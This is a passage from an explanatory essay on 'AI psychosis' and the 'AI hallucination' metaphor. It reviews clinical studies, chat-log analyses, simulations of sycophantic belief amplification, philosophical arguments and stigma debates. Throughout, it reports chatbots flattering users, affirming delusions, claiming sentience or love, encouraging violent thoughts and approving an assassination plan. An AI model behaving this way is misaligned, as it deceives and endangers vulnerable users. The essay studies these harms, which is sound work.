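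At first, someone who is drifting can still see how absurd their new outlook would seem to others, an insight that is lost in psychosis. "Existential drift" could therefore describe the weeks before a crisis, when the person is not yet ill by any standard definition and a friend might still be able to help. But *Rethinking AI Psychosis* acknowledges that it is hard to tell where severe drift ends and psychosis starts, and warns against equating drift with schizophrenia. Hospitals could not count cases without a clear boundary, and worried parents are unlikely to search for the phrase.

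### Radio, television, chatbot

Some psychologists and psychiatrists doubt that "AI psychosis" names anything new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. Patients once believed that the radio was sending them messages, then the television, then websites. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, traces the pattern back more than a century.

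The content of a delusion tends to match the technology involved. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, another review from 2026, links fears of surveillance to the algorithms that choose what people see online. Some patients thought social media platforms were reading their minds or selecting posts to harass them. Chatbots lend themselves more to the belief that a message has a special personal meaning, because their fluency makes it easy to imagine an intention behind their replies.

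On this view "AI psychosis" makes no more sense than "television psychosis". John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, accepts much of this in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*. He says nobody would reasonably claim that television makes people psychotic, but he adds that he can tell a patient convincingly that the television is not talking to them. A chatbot does talk to its users, so a user who thinks the replies are meant for him is, in a sense, right. His mistake is about what kind of thing is replying and how much its agreement is worth, which is harder to correct than a television viewer's plainly false belief that a newsreader is addressing her personally.

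Carlbring and Andersson also think this interactivity is the important change. Girgis calls the phenomenon new in quantity but not in kind. Before chatbots, his patients often told him that online articles and videos supported their unusual ideas. He thinks people absorb an idea more readily from something that responds as a human would. The old pattern therefore explains why delusions feature chatbots, but it does not show whether chatbots make delusions more common or more severe.

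### The four roles a chatbot can play

Torous addressed that gap in *The Lancet* with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux. They distinguished four roles, which Torous explains in an interview with the *Harvard Gazette*.

As a catalyst, the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone who has never had a psychotic illness. Torous considers this the truest form of AI psychosis, but very rare and very hard to prove. The man with the secret mission may be an example, since he had never been mentally ill before. Even a catalyst is only part of the cause. Under the stress-vulnerability model, which the psychologists Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977, psychosis develops when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can cope with. A break-up can also trigger psychosis, but people don't name the resulting psychosis after the break-up.

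A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it makes existing symptoms worse. Torous imagines a patient who is managing an illness well until a pretend romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and leads them to see fewer people. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, including Girgis, call this "delusion amplification".

A chatbot acts as a co-author when it helps develop a story that encourages the user to do something dangerous. In 2021 a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. Court records later showed that a chatbot had supported his claim to be an assassin and encouraged his plan.

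A chatbot is the object of a delusion when the delusion is about the chatbot. For example, a person developing schizophrenia may become convinced that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia.

One chatbot can play several roles in a delusion. If the allegations in the Gavalas lawsuit are true, Gemini was the object of Gavalas's delusion, because he believed it was conscious. If it also helped him plan to intercept the truck, it was a co-author of the delusion too.

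"AI psychosis" does not specify what role AI plays, but most people will probably take it to mean that AI causes the psychosis, because similar names often work that way. Steroids cause steroid psychosis, and altitude causes altitude sickness, though postpartum psychosis is named after its timing. Researchers often use the term more broadly, which a reader who sees only a headline has no reason to suspect. *The Psychogenic Machine*, for example, applies it where chatbot use appears to "trigger, exacerbate, or contribute to" symptoms.

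Torous complains that people now apply the label to any case involving AI, which obscures the cases where a chatbot may really have induced psychosis. He would rather ask in each case whether the chatbot was the catalyst.

### What the Vanderbilt records show

On October 7, 2026, *JAMA Psychiatry* published a study by Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues that applied the four roles to real patients. They searched for words related to AI in the notes from more than 578,000 clinical encounters, covering everyone who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 1, 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, and April 15, 2026. They then kept the patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and sorted them by what clinicians had written about chatbots.

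That left 73 people out of 215,712. For 28 of them (about 1 in 7,700 of all the patients), the researchers judged that using a chatbot had made the symptoms worse, and they called this AI psychosis. Another 17 used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. In these records, the old pattern of delusions taking up new technology was therefore as common as harm from using a chatbot.

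Among the 28 patients with AI psychosis, the chatbot was an amplifier for 18, the object of the delusion for six, a catalyst for three and a co-author for one. The catalyst role, which the label most readily suggests, accounted for about one case in nine.

Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the harmless users and 29% of those with delusions about AI but no recorded use. It would be easy to conclude that chatbots had started these illnesses. But only three patients were catalyst cases, so at least 14 of the 17 first episodes were not. At least seven of the 17 must have been amplifier cases, in which the symptoms were already there. (Torous reserves "amplifier" for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, so the study seems to have used the word more loosely.)

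Sheffield suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in their first episode are "hungry for answers" about experiences that confuse them, and take their questions to a chatbot. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger than the rest, and young people may use chatbots more. Doctors may also ask first-episode patients more questions about their recent habits.

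The timing of the cases is also suggestive. Twenty-four of the 28 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date. But chatbot use was growing quickly, and doctors were hearing more about the problem, which gave them more reason to record it. Only 15 of the 28 patients are recorded as using ChatGPT.

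According to Psychiatric News, the study is limited because it covers a single medical centre and nobody has clinically validated its system for rating cases. The total may also be too low, because chatbot use does not appear in doctors' notes unless somebody asks about it, as Lee (2026) points out in a Korean blog post, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*. It could also be too high, because the notes may repeat a patient's or a relative's theory about what went wrong. The 0.013% figure is a share of all mental health patients, including those who came about anxiety or depression, so the share among patients with psychosis would be higher.

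Chat logs would give a better idea of whether the delusion or the heavy use came first. Sarma's group is inviting patients to share theirs so it can compare them with the course of each illness.

### Why OpenAI's figure is not comparable

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is more than five times the Vanderbilt percentage, but the two figures measure different things.

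| | Vanderbilt study | OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.013% | 0.07% |
| Of whom | Mental health patients at one medical centre | Everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week |
| Period | More than three years | One week |
| What counts as a case | A psychotic illness that chatbot use seems to have made worse | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Where the evidence comes from | Doctors' notes | Users' conversations |

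Jutla and colleagues cite a figure of about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. That number is alarming, but it includes anyone who shows the signs, whatever the cause, so it is not a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia in the general population at about 1%. At that rate, millions of ChatGPT users will develop it at some point in their lives, and many of them would do so even if ChatGPT did not exist.

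OpenAI's method can also flag people who aren't ill and miss people who are. A novelist drafting a paranoid character might show "possible signs", while a man with severe delusions who asks only for recipes, like some of the harmless users at Vanderbilt, would probably show none.

The Vanderbilt percentage is no better a measure of the risk to users. It is a share of patients at one centre, including those who never used a chatbot, so it leaves out everyone who never sought care there. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to follow chatbot users and similar non-users and compare how many in each group become psychotic. Neither figure comes from such a comparison.

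### The case for an imprecise name

Hudon and Stip know the objections to "AI psychosis" but still use it as a "descriptive and heuristic label", not as a diagnosis. A good argument for using it is that a short, memorable name seems to have drawn attention to a problem that years of clinical observation had not. Girgis says that he and his colleagues had for years seen the internet reinforce patients' unusual ideas, but that people discussed it much less. Then journalists began to call him about AI psychosis. However, the lawsuits and deaths would have attracted attention under any name.

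The label may also help patients directly. A mother worried about the nights her son spends talking to a chatbot can search for "AI psychosis" and find a psychiatrist's advice. Sheffield wants psychiatrists to ask patients regularly how they use AI, and a doctor who has heard of AI psychosis is more likely to think of asking. If more doctors ask, the records will become more complete and the next estimate will be more reliable than the 0.013% figure.

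Doctors still don't need to write "AI psychosis" in a patient's notes. The phrase leaves out which symptoms the patient has, whether they began before the chatbot use, and what part the chatbot played, all of which affect treatment. Taking the chatbot away will do little for the illness if the chatbot is only the object of a delusion, but it may be the most useful thing a doctor can do if the chatbot is keeping the patient awake every night. The title of Munkholm and Østergaard's report on the man with the secret mission begins with the diagnosis, a first episode of mania with delusions of grandeur and reference.

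## How a false output differs from a delusional belief

If a chatbot cites a case that no court decided, the citation is wrong whoever reads it, and anyone can establish this by comparing the text with the facts or with the source it should follow. A delusion is a belief held by a person, and a psychiatrist looks for it by asking how sure the person is and how they respond to evidence against the belief. Suppose two lawyers use the false citation, and a colleague tells them that the case doesn't exist. One is embarrassed and deletes it. The other, who may be deluded, concludes that someone has removed the case from the records to silence her.

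The border between a delusion and an ordinary false belief is less clear. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that a delusion can lack certainty, resistance to correction or impossible content, and that superstitions and conspiracy theories can have all three. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that psychiatrists may have to give more weight to how a belief affects someone's life, because people increasingly disagree about what counts as shared reality. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) gives the example of a user who firmly believes that a chatbot loves him, despite repeated evidence against it, and whose marriage ends as a result. It places such a belief at the mild end of the pathological range. These papers disagree about where delusion begins, but all judge it by the person's life and thinking rather than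 the chatbot's text.

### Four cases

A lawyer who trusts an invented citation has an ordinary false belief, and even people who ought to know the risks can make this mistake. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) recounts that a law firm representing Anthropic used the company's own model, Claude, to format citations in April 2025, and the model introduced errors that came to light in court. The remedy was to correct the citations, and no one needed psychiatric treatment.

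In the second case, a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His doctors, Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues, diagnosed bromide poisoning, which can cause psychosis. They published the case in 2025 as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

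The man's doctors never saw his chat log, so nobody knows what ChatGPT told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have read a chemically correct statement that was dangerous to apply to food. He was being poisoned, as he believed, but by the bromide he used as a salt substitute. The chatbot's agreement probably played no part in his delusion.

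The woman who thought she could reach her dead brother had a delusion that a chatbot directly encouraged. According to Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), she was convinced that he had left behind a digital avatar for her to unlock. ChatGPT wrote of a door that was "waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm". This is false if it means that the avatar existed, but if it is a metaphor, there is almost nothing in it to check. ChatGPT also told her, "You're not crazy", which it had no basis for saying. A fact-checker might have flagged one or both of these lines, but their main effect was to encourage her.

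A delusion could also grow without any factual error by the chatbot. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when he entered the room, and that he thinks they are plotting against him. The chatbot might reply that this must have been painful, that he is right to trust his instincts and that few people are so observant. This reply contains no claim about the colleagues that anyone could look up, but the man might return the next day with three more incidents that he takes as evidence of a plot.

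Real conversations are rarely so free of error. Jaswant Singh Chail, the teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle, told his chatbot "Sarai" that he was an assassin. Osler quotes it replying that it was "impressed" and that his plan was "very wise". A fact-checker could not easily mark these compliments as false. But when he asked whether it still loved him, it answered "Absolutely I do", which is false if a chatbot cannot love anyone.

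### How agreement feeds a belief

The imagined man's suspicion could grow in a loop that starts when he types it to the chatbot, because the chatbot's training makes it likely to agree. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people rate highly. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so the model learns to tell them so, which is the main source of sycophancy.

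The chatbot may go beyond agreeing and suggest that the colleagues envy him, which supplies a motive for the plot he suspects. He takes the reply as a second opinion from something that sounds knowledgeable, and becomes more certain. He may also stop discussing the matter with friends, who would question it. His next message describes the plot as a fact. The program computes its next answer from text that includes this message and its own earlier replies, so a reply that treats the plot as real becomes more likely. If the product uses past conversations, starting a new one may not break the loop.

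Dohnány and colleagues call this "bidirectional belief amplification" in *Technological folie à deux*. They tested it with 300 simulated ten-turn conversations, in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. The simulated users had different degrees of paranoia and discussed a worrying event at work. Each chatbot had one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other.

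The simulation included no people, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. It therefore shows that the loop can occur between two copies of a language model, but not how often it happens to people or how strongly it affects them.

### What real chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, most were with GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 28 descriptions of behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used another language model to identify which messages matched them. In a check of 560 of its classifications, 77.9% matched the majority judgment of human raters.

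Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages.

The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures count summaries of what the user has just said as sycophantic. Such summaries made up 36.3% of chatbot messages and are not always flattery, since a good listener also summarizes to check understanding. The team recruited people who reported harm, left out logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group, so the study cannot show that chatbots flattered these users more than other users.

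Some of the worst replies were not factual errors. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 17% and 33.3%. Even the lower figure is alarming. A program that checked every statement against an encyclopaedia could miss all of these replies.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 people to estimate who was influencing whom. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. The team treated each such message as a push towards further delusional messages, which weakens with every turn:

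push after n turns = β × e^(−λn)

Here β is the initial strength and λ is the rate of decay. The half-life is the number of turns the affected party takes for the push to fall to half its initial strength.

| Direction of influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages on the chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot's messages on its own later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 |
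| User's messages on their own later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user who states a delusion strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but almost none of that direct effect remains after five turns. A delusional message from the chatbot itself still has about a quarter of its initial effect on the chatbot by then. These effects add up because new messages arrive before the effect of old ones has gone. On average, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. Conversation history therefore affects the chatbot's replies even if the user says nothing further about the belief.

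The model fitted the logs much worse when the team removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence against the view that chatbots only echo what users already believe, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused anything, because the user and the chatbot may both write stranger things when the conversation turns to a favourite theory. The labels may also have exaggerated the link, because the program that labelled each message read the three before it. If a user answered a wild claim with "Yes, exactly", the claim could determine the reply's label.

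Both studies also label messages, while a delusion is a way of believing. They tried to exclude jokes and fiction, but a user who half believes a theory can write the same sentence as one who is certain of it, so the logs are better evidence of how delusional talk grows than of how conviction grows.

### Tests with simulated users

Simulated users let researchers give several models the same conversation without putting anyone at risk. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested fifteen widely used models with the same 30 scripted messages from a user who moves gradually from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. A fixed script makes the comparison fair, but the user gets worse whatever the model replies, so the test covers only the user's effect on the model and not the reverse.

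*The Psychogenic Machine* finds that models tend to perpetuate delusions and intervene too little. Its scenarios come from known reports, so they may miss other kinds of delusion. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a test by Samuel Paech in which every model reinforced delusions, but notes that none of the earlier tests it reviews, including Paech's, used real conversations.

It is also hard to know whether a simulated user resembles a patient. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology read simulated messages without the rest of the conversation and rated each one for distress and for beliefs that seemed disconnected from reality. Such ratings can confirm that a message sounds deluded, but not that the simulated user would resist good evidence as a deluded person does.

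### Whether a rational user would be safe

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether only careless or ill people can be drawn in. It uses a mathematical model of a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

Suppose a vaccine is safe, but a chatbot user is unsure whether it is. In each round she says "safe" or "dangerous", with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two news items, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and may make it up.

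If the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, each report shifts her odds by a factor of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, she becomes more than 99% sure of the falsehood once she has seen twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones. This hardly ever happens within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the simulated conversations with one that always flatters and is free to invent, depending on which opinion the user happened to voice first.

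More surprisingly, a sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user without saying anything false. When the user says that the vaccine is dangerous, the chance that at least one of the two genuine items supports her is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. The chatbot reports that item and leaves out the other. A user who is nearly convinced of the danger, and keeps saying so, sees misleading evidence 64% of the time, although every item is real. If only a share π of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, the figure is 40% + 24% × π, which passes 50% when π is about 42%. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that 50% to 70% of leading models' replies are sycophantic. In their simulations, making the chatbot truthful lowered the rate of false certainty, but not to the level of an impartial chatbot.

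Warning the user also reduced the risk but did not remove it. A user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her, and tried to work out how often, was much harder to mislead, but moderate flattery still put her at greater risk than an impartial chatbot did. Heavy flattery using made-up evidence was less effective because she noticed it. Flattery using selected true facts was harder to detect, so it misled her more than made-up evidence did. Chandra and colleagues mention two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

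The paper uses "delusional spiral" to mean reaching 99% confidence in something false. This differs from a clinical delusion because the user in its model would give up her belief if enough good evidence arrived. The model explains how a false belief can become strong, but not how it becomes impossible to shift with evidence. The user also has no source of information except the chatbot, so the model fits someone who has stopped talking to other people better than someone who can mention the vaccine to a nurse.

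### Whether people can "hallucinate with" a chatbot

Osler, a University of Exeter philosopher who co-wrote *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, challenges the neat division between a false text and a deluded person. She argues that people worry too much about AI hallucinating "at" them and overlook how they may come to hallucinate "with" it.

Osler's argument starts from the idea that thinking can extend beyond the brain. In an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in a notebook. He relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his memory. Osler replaces the notebook with a chatbot, which includes an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" in a list of Otto's favourite places. Otto then searches Manhattan for a museum he seems to remember. Osler argues that if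 the chatbot is part of how he remembers, the error has distorted his memory as well as giving him false information.

In Chail's case, the false belief came from the user. Osler argues that the chatbot Sarai served as both a notebook for his plans and a companion who approved of them, which made a private fantasy feel shared. She therefore describes his delusion as distributed across him and the chatbot. Since patients often do not act on their delusions, she also speculates that this approval helped turn his belief into action, though one case cannot settle that.

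An obvious objection is that Otto has a false memory, not a hallucination, because he has perceived nothing. Osler largely concedes this. She uses "hallucination" loosely and says readers can take her argument to be only about delusions. She imagines one actual hallucination, in which someone on hallucinogenic drugs hears a knocking that isn't there and asks a chatbot what to do. If the chatbot doesn't question the knocking, the sound may come to seem more real, but the drugs produced it. In another of her examples, faulty smart glasses display an object that the wearer takes to be really there. Here the technology does produce the experience, but the wearer sees a real image, so the mistake is closer to an illusion.

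A more serious objection is that helping to cause a belief is different from being part of it. A friend who applauds every plan may keep someone committed to a foolish one, but that person is still the one who believes in it. Osler can answer that distribution comes in degrees, and that Chail's chatbot, Sarai, was always available, personal to him and closely involved in his planning. She compares this to a long-married couple who piece together a memory that neither could produce alone. The comparison works well for the plan, which developed through the conversations. It works less well for the conviction, because both spouses can believe the shared memory, while there is little evidence that Sarai believed anything.

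*Speaking to No One* (2026) offers a way round this difficulty by treating folie à deux as a kind of relationship, with unequal influence and isolation from people who might object. It argues that such a relationship can exist with only one believer. Similarly, *Playing with the dials of belief* describes AI-associated delusions as fixed false beliefs that a person and an AI construct together. Both are plausible explanations of how a delusion develops, and neither requires the AI to be deluded.

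Osler is right that examining only the patient or only the chat log can miss how the belief grew. The delusion is still the patient's, however. If Chail's phone had broken, Sarai's replies would have stopped, but he might well have stayed convinced that he was an assassin.

Osler's argument also implies a limit to fact-checking. She writes that if a user asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that the user's mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to the mother or hiring a lawyer. The advice may be sound if the vault exists, but Claude has no record of the family's affairs to check the story against. Delusions often concern private matters like this, such as a neighbour's motives or a colleague's glance.

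### Matching the remedy to the failure

The four cases need different remedies. An engineer could stop a chatbot from flattering users without making it less likely to invent a legal precedent, because blunt answers can also be false.

| Case | Most useful remedy | Remedy that would miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's invented citation | A search of legal records, and a lawyer who reads the result | Less flattery |
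| The man who took bromide | A question about what the substitute was for, a health warning and, once he was ill, treatment for poisoning | Checking only whether bromide can replace chloride |
| The woman and her dead brother | Replies that acknowledge grief without promising contact, and medical attention to her sleep and medication | Correcting isolated factual errors |
| The man who suspects his colleagues | Replies that neither endorse nor embellish the plot, and contact with someone who knows him | Any check limited to public facts |

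Flatly contradicting a delusion would be a poor alternative to agreeing with it, because contradiction is often ineffective, as Mehta and colleagues note. Carlbring and Andersson recommend that a chatbot acknowledge the emotion without endorsing the belief, offer other explanations and encourage the user to contact someone they trust. For the man at work, it could say that the silence sounds uncomfortable, mention that people often stop talking when someone walks in, and ask whether he has a friend he could talk to. Carlbring and Andersson also want software to detect signs of psychosis and switch to a safer style of reply, and want clinical products to pass worrying conversations to trained staff.

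Based on the chat logs, developers could take two further measures. They could limit how much of a troubling conversation carries over into later replies, because a chatbot's delusional messages make more of them likely. They could also follow Moore and colleagues' recommendation that general-purpose chatbots stop professing love or claiming to be sentient. That would remove some false statements and some of the emotional pull, but it would also restrict harmless role-play. One of their participants began writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

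Companies have less commercial reason to reduce flattery than to correct citations to invented court cases, because many customers enjoy being agreed with. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after public criticism, then restored some of its friendliness within weeks because users complained that it had become cold.

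## Do these words stigmatise people with mental illness?

People with schizophrenia or psychosis already face stigma, and can lose friends, work or a doctor's trust because of it. In 2023 several psychiatrists argued that calling chatbot errors "hallucinations" makes this stigma worse, and critics of the label "AI psychosis" have since worried that it will shame people who need help. People who have experienced hallucinations or psychosis disagree with one another about these terms.

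### What people who hear voices say

In an essay for NAMI, an American mental health charity, a person with schizoaffective disorder (symptoms of schizophrenia combined with severe mood changes) writes, "It never occurred to me to associate the word 'hallucination' with my experiences." The writer still isn't sure that other people mean the same thing by the word.

Intervoice, a network for people who hear voices, rejects the clinical term "auditory hallucinations" because it makes the experience seem "unreal and meaningless". The AI sense of the word gives the network more reason to object, since a hallucinated court case is unreal and useless to the lawyer who cites it. In *The phenomenon of voice hearing*, the researcher Simon McCarthy-Jones recalls briefly trying to print "hallucination" with a line through it. He thinks professionals should negotiate the wording with the person who hears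 the voices, though he admits that even "hearing voices" suggests madness to many people.

Sascha Altman DuBrul, a therapist who has himself been psychotic, told trainee psychiatrists at Bellevue Hospital in New York that the story people tell about an experience shapes what it becomes. Two weeks later he was back at Bellevue in handcuffs after smashing satellite dishes on a rooftop, convinced that he was intercepting alien transmissions. In *The Machine Will Never Say I’m Losing You*, published in The Ideas Letter, he writes that for people in such states "nothing is more destabilizing than being told that what they experienced meant nothing". He cites the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who found that people in Chennai and Accra more often heard the voices of relatives or gods, while those in San Mateo, California, more often heard threatening strangers. Her finding supports his view that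 people's surroundings affect the voices they hear, but these places differ in much more than the words people use.

Some people prefer the clinical words. *How to talk about Multi-sensory Experiences in CAMHS settings* (Petrussa, Malpass and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for staff in child and adolescent mental health services, written with young people who have such experiences and with parents. It lists "delusional" as unhelpful because the word feels dismissive and stigmatising. But one contributor distrusted nicer-sounding terms and said that "sometimes labels with more stigma are better suited to describe my experiences".

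DuBrul's essay is about chatbots but doesn't discuss the phrase "AI hallucination". Complaints about the phrase seem to have come from psychiatrists, not patients. They may still be valid, since patients may have more pressing complaints. In GOOD, a writer with schizophrenia describes Facebook friends who are sure that any school shooter must have the illness. In Broadview, an educator who gives talks about living with schizophrenia recalls a man in the audience asking, "When did you first learn you were a schizophrenic?" The educator replied that the correct term is "person with schizophrenia". These two writers object to being linked with violence and being reduced to a diagnosis, and a chatbot's false citation doesn't suggest either of those things.

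### The psychiatrists' objection

Østergaard, the psychiatrist who first asked whether chatbots might generate delusions, raised the question of stigma with Kristoffer Nielbo in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023. They consider "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatising, according to *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, an announcement from Nielbo's research centre, the Center for Humanities Computing. Maleki and colleagues argue that the metaphor ties a fault in AI to a symptom of particular illnesses, especially schizophrenia, and so may undo some of the work psychiatrists and others have done to reduce stigma.

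Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, made the same complaint that August in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports. He was responding to an article by Teva Brender, a doctor in San Francisco, and recommended "confabulation" instead of "hallucination". Brender agreed that the AI use of "hallucination" was stigmatising and "should be abandoned", but objected that "confabulation" makes a program sound alive.

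In *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) argue that "hallucination" stigmatises both patients and AI systems, and they propose "AI misinformation" instead. People without medical or technical training can understand this term, but many readers will take it to mean propaganda that somebody made with AI. The claim that "hallucination" stigmatises AI systems is hard to accept, because nothing suggests that a program suffers from a bad reputation. It also seems inconsistent with their wish to avoid giving AI lifelike characteristics.

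Robin Emsley (2023) preferred "fabrication" to "hallucination" in an editorial, objecting only that "hallucination" is inaccurate. He ended with a psychiatric comparison, likening ChatGPT to a colleague with "pseudologia fantastica", or compulsive lying. Even so, he sometimes gets credit for the stigma argument. Sui and colleagues, for example, cite him when they say that "confabulation" is more sensitive to people with mental disorders.

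Put as a series of claims, the objection runs as follows:

1. Readers who meet the phrase "AI hallucination" connect it with people who hallucinate.
2. The phrase links hallucination to something bad, namely unreliability.
3. Because of that link, readers come to think worse of people who hallucinate, or treat them worse.
4. A different name would avoid the harm without passing it on to someone else.

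### Whether readers think of patients

When the AI sense of "hallucination" was new to the public, some writers explained it through illness. In *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023), Undark asked readers to imagine someone who hears voices and comes to believe that they are messages from a higher power, an alien intelligence or a government agency. In the same month, three doctors associated the word with a drug instead. Beutel, Geerits and Kielstein (2023) gave *Artificial hallucination*, their letter to a medical journal about ChatGPT's errors, the subtitle "GPT on LSD?" Drug use carries its own stigma, but not that of schizophrenia.

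Healthy people also hallucinate, for example as they fall asleep, so saying that a chatbot hallucinated doesn't name an illness. This is one of the better replies to the objection that the word stigmatises people with mental illness. Calling a government's policy "schizophrenic" does name a diagnosis, and people with that diagnosis can hear it used this way.

By 2026 the link seems to have weakened further. PsySSA's *When AI Meets Schizophrenia* (2026), an article by South African psychologists for World Schizophrenia Awareness Day, assumes that readers know the phrase "AI hallucination" but explains that the word comes from psychiatry. The psychologists evidently expected some readers not to know this. They also used the shared word to introduce an explanation of schizophrenia, a small benefit that the objection overlooks.

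A settled technical meaning for "AI hallucination" protects patients from public prejudice better than it protects them from being hurt by the term. The term can change public attitudes only if many readers connect it with patients, at least vaguely. But it can hurt a woman who has just learned that the voices she hears are hallucinations even if she alone makes the connection, and she probably will.

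### Whether the word suggests unreliability

"Hallucination" is a criticism when people say it of a chatbot, and it often means a confident false statement. In the clinical sense, a hallucination is an unusual perception, such as hearing a voice that nobody else hears. Having one doesn't mean that a person is wrong about her rent, her medication or what her neighbour did last night. If the chatbot meaning influenced the clinical one, people would start to take "she hallucinates" to mean that what she says is false.

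The young people who worked on the guide by Petrussa and colleagues objected to "patient denies", a stock phrase in medical notes, because it casts doubt on them and makes them prove their own experience. They also disliked "lacks insight", which they said staff often use unfairly to justify making decisions without consulting them. One parent recalled how much it meant, after being dismissed for a long time, to hear a clinician say that the service believed the child was having these experiences.

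Patients had trouble getting people to believe them long before anyone spoke of AI hallucinations. Using the word for AI errors could add to that trouble, but it would be hard to tell by how much.

### Illness and impairment as figures of speech

The worry about "hallucination" is part of an older argument about using illness as a metaphor. In *Illness as Metaphor* (1978), Susan Sontag, who had been a cancer patient, objected to people who call whatever they most hate in politics a cancer. She argued that it hardly helps patients to hear the name of their disease used for the worst thing the speaker can think of.

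Disability scholars have extended this criticism to everyday phrases such as "blind to the evidence", which treats not seeing as not knowing. Computing has many such expressions. Programmers run a "sanity check" to see whether a result is plausible, and call a program with features removed "crippled". Google's style guide for software documentation tells writers to avoid both.

"Double-blind", "sanity check" and "crippled" treat the trait they refer to differently. Blindness is a merit in a double-blind trial, because patients and doctors who don't know who received the real drug can't let their hopes affect the results. "Sanity check" makes sanity the standard and only implies insanity. "Crippled" is the harshest of the three, because it makes the impairment itself the fault. "Hallucination" in its AI sense is closest to "crippled". In an older computing use, a program hallucinated the missing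 detail in a blurred face, and this sense was more like "double-blind" because the hallucination was useful.

Not all disability scholars want a list of forbidden words. In *Seeing What We Know* (2010), Amy Vidali argues against policing metaphors and would rather have disabled people reinterpret them and invent new ones. McCarthy-Jones similarly sees reclaiming the language as a challenge for voice-hearers. A rule against "hallucination" would satisfy some critics, but it wouldn't give people who hear voices any more say in how others describe them.

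### What research on "schizophrenic" can and cannot show

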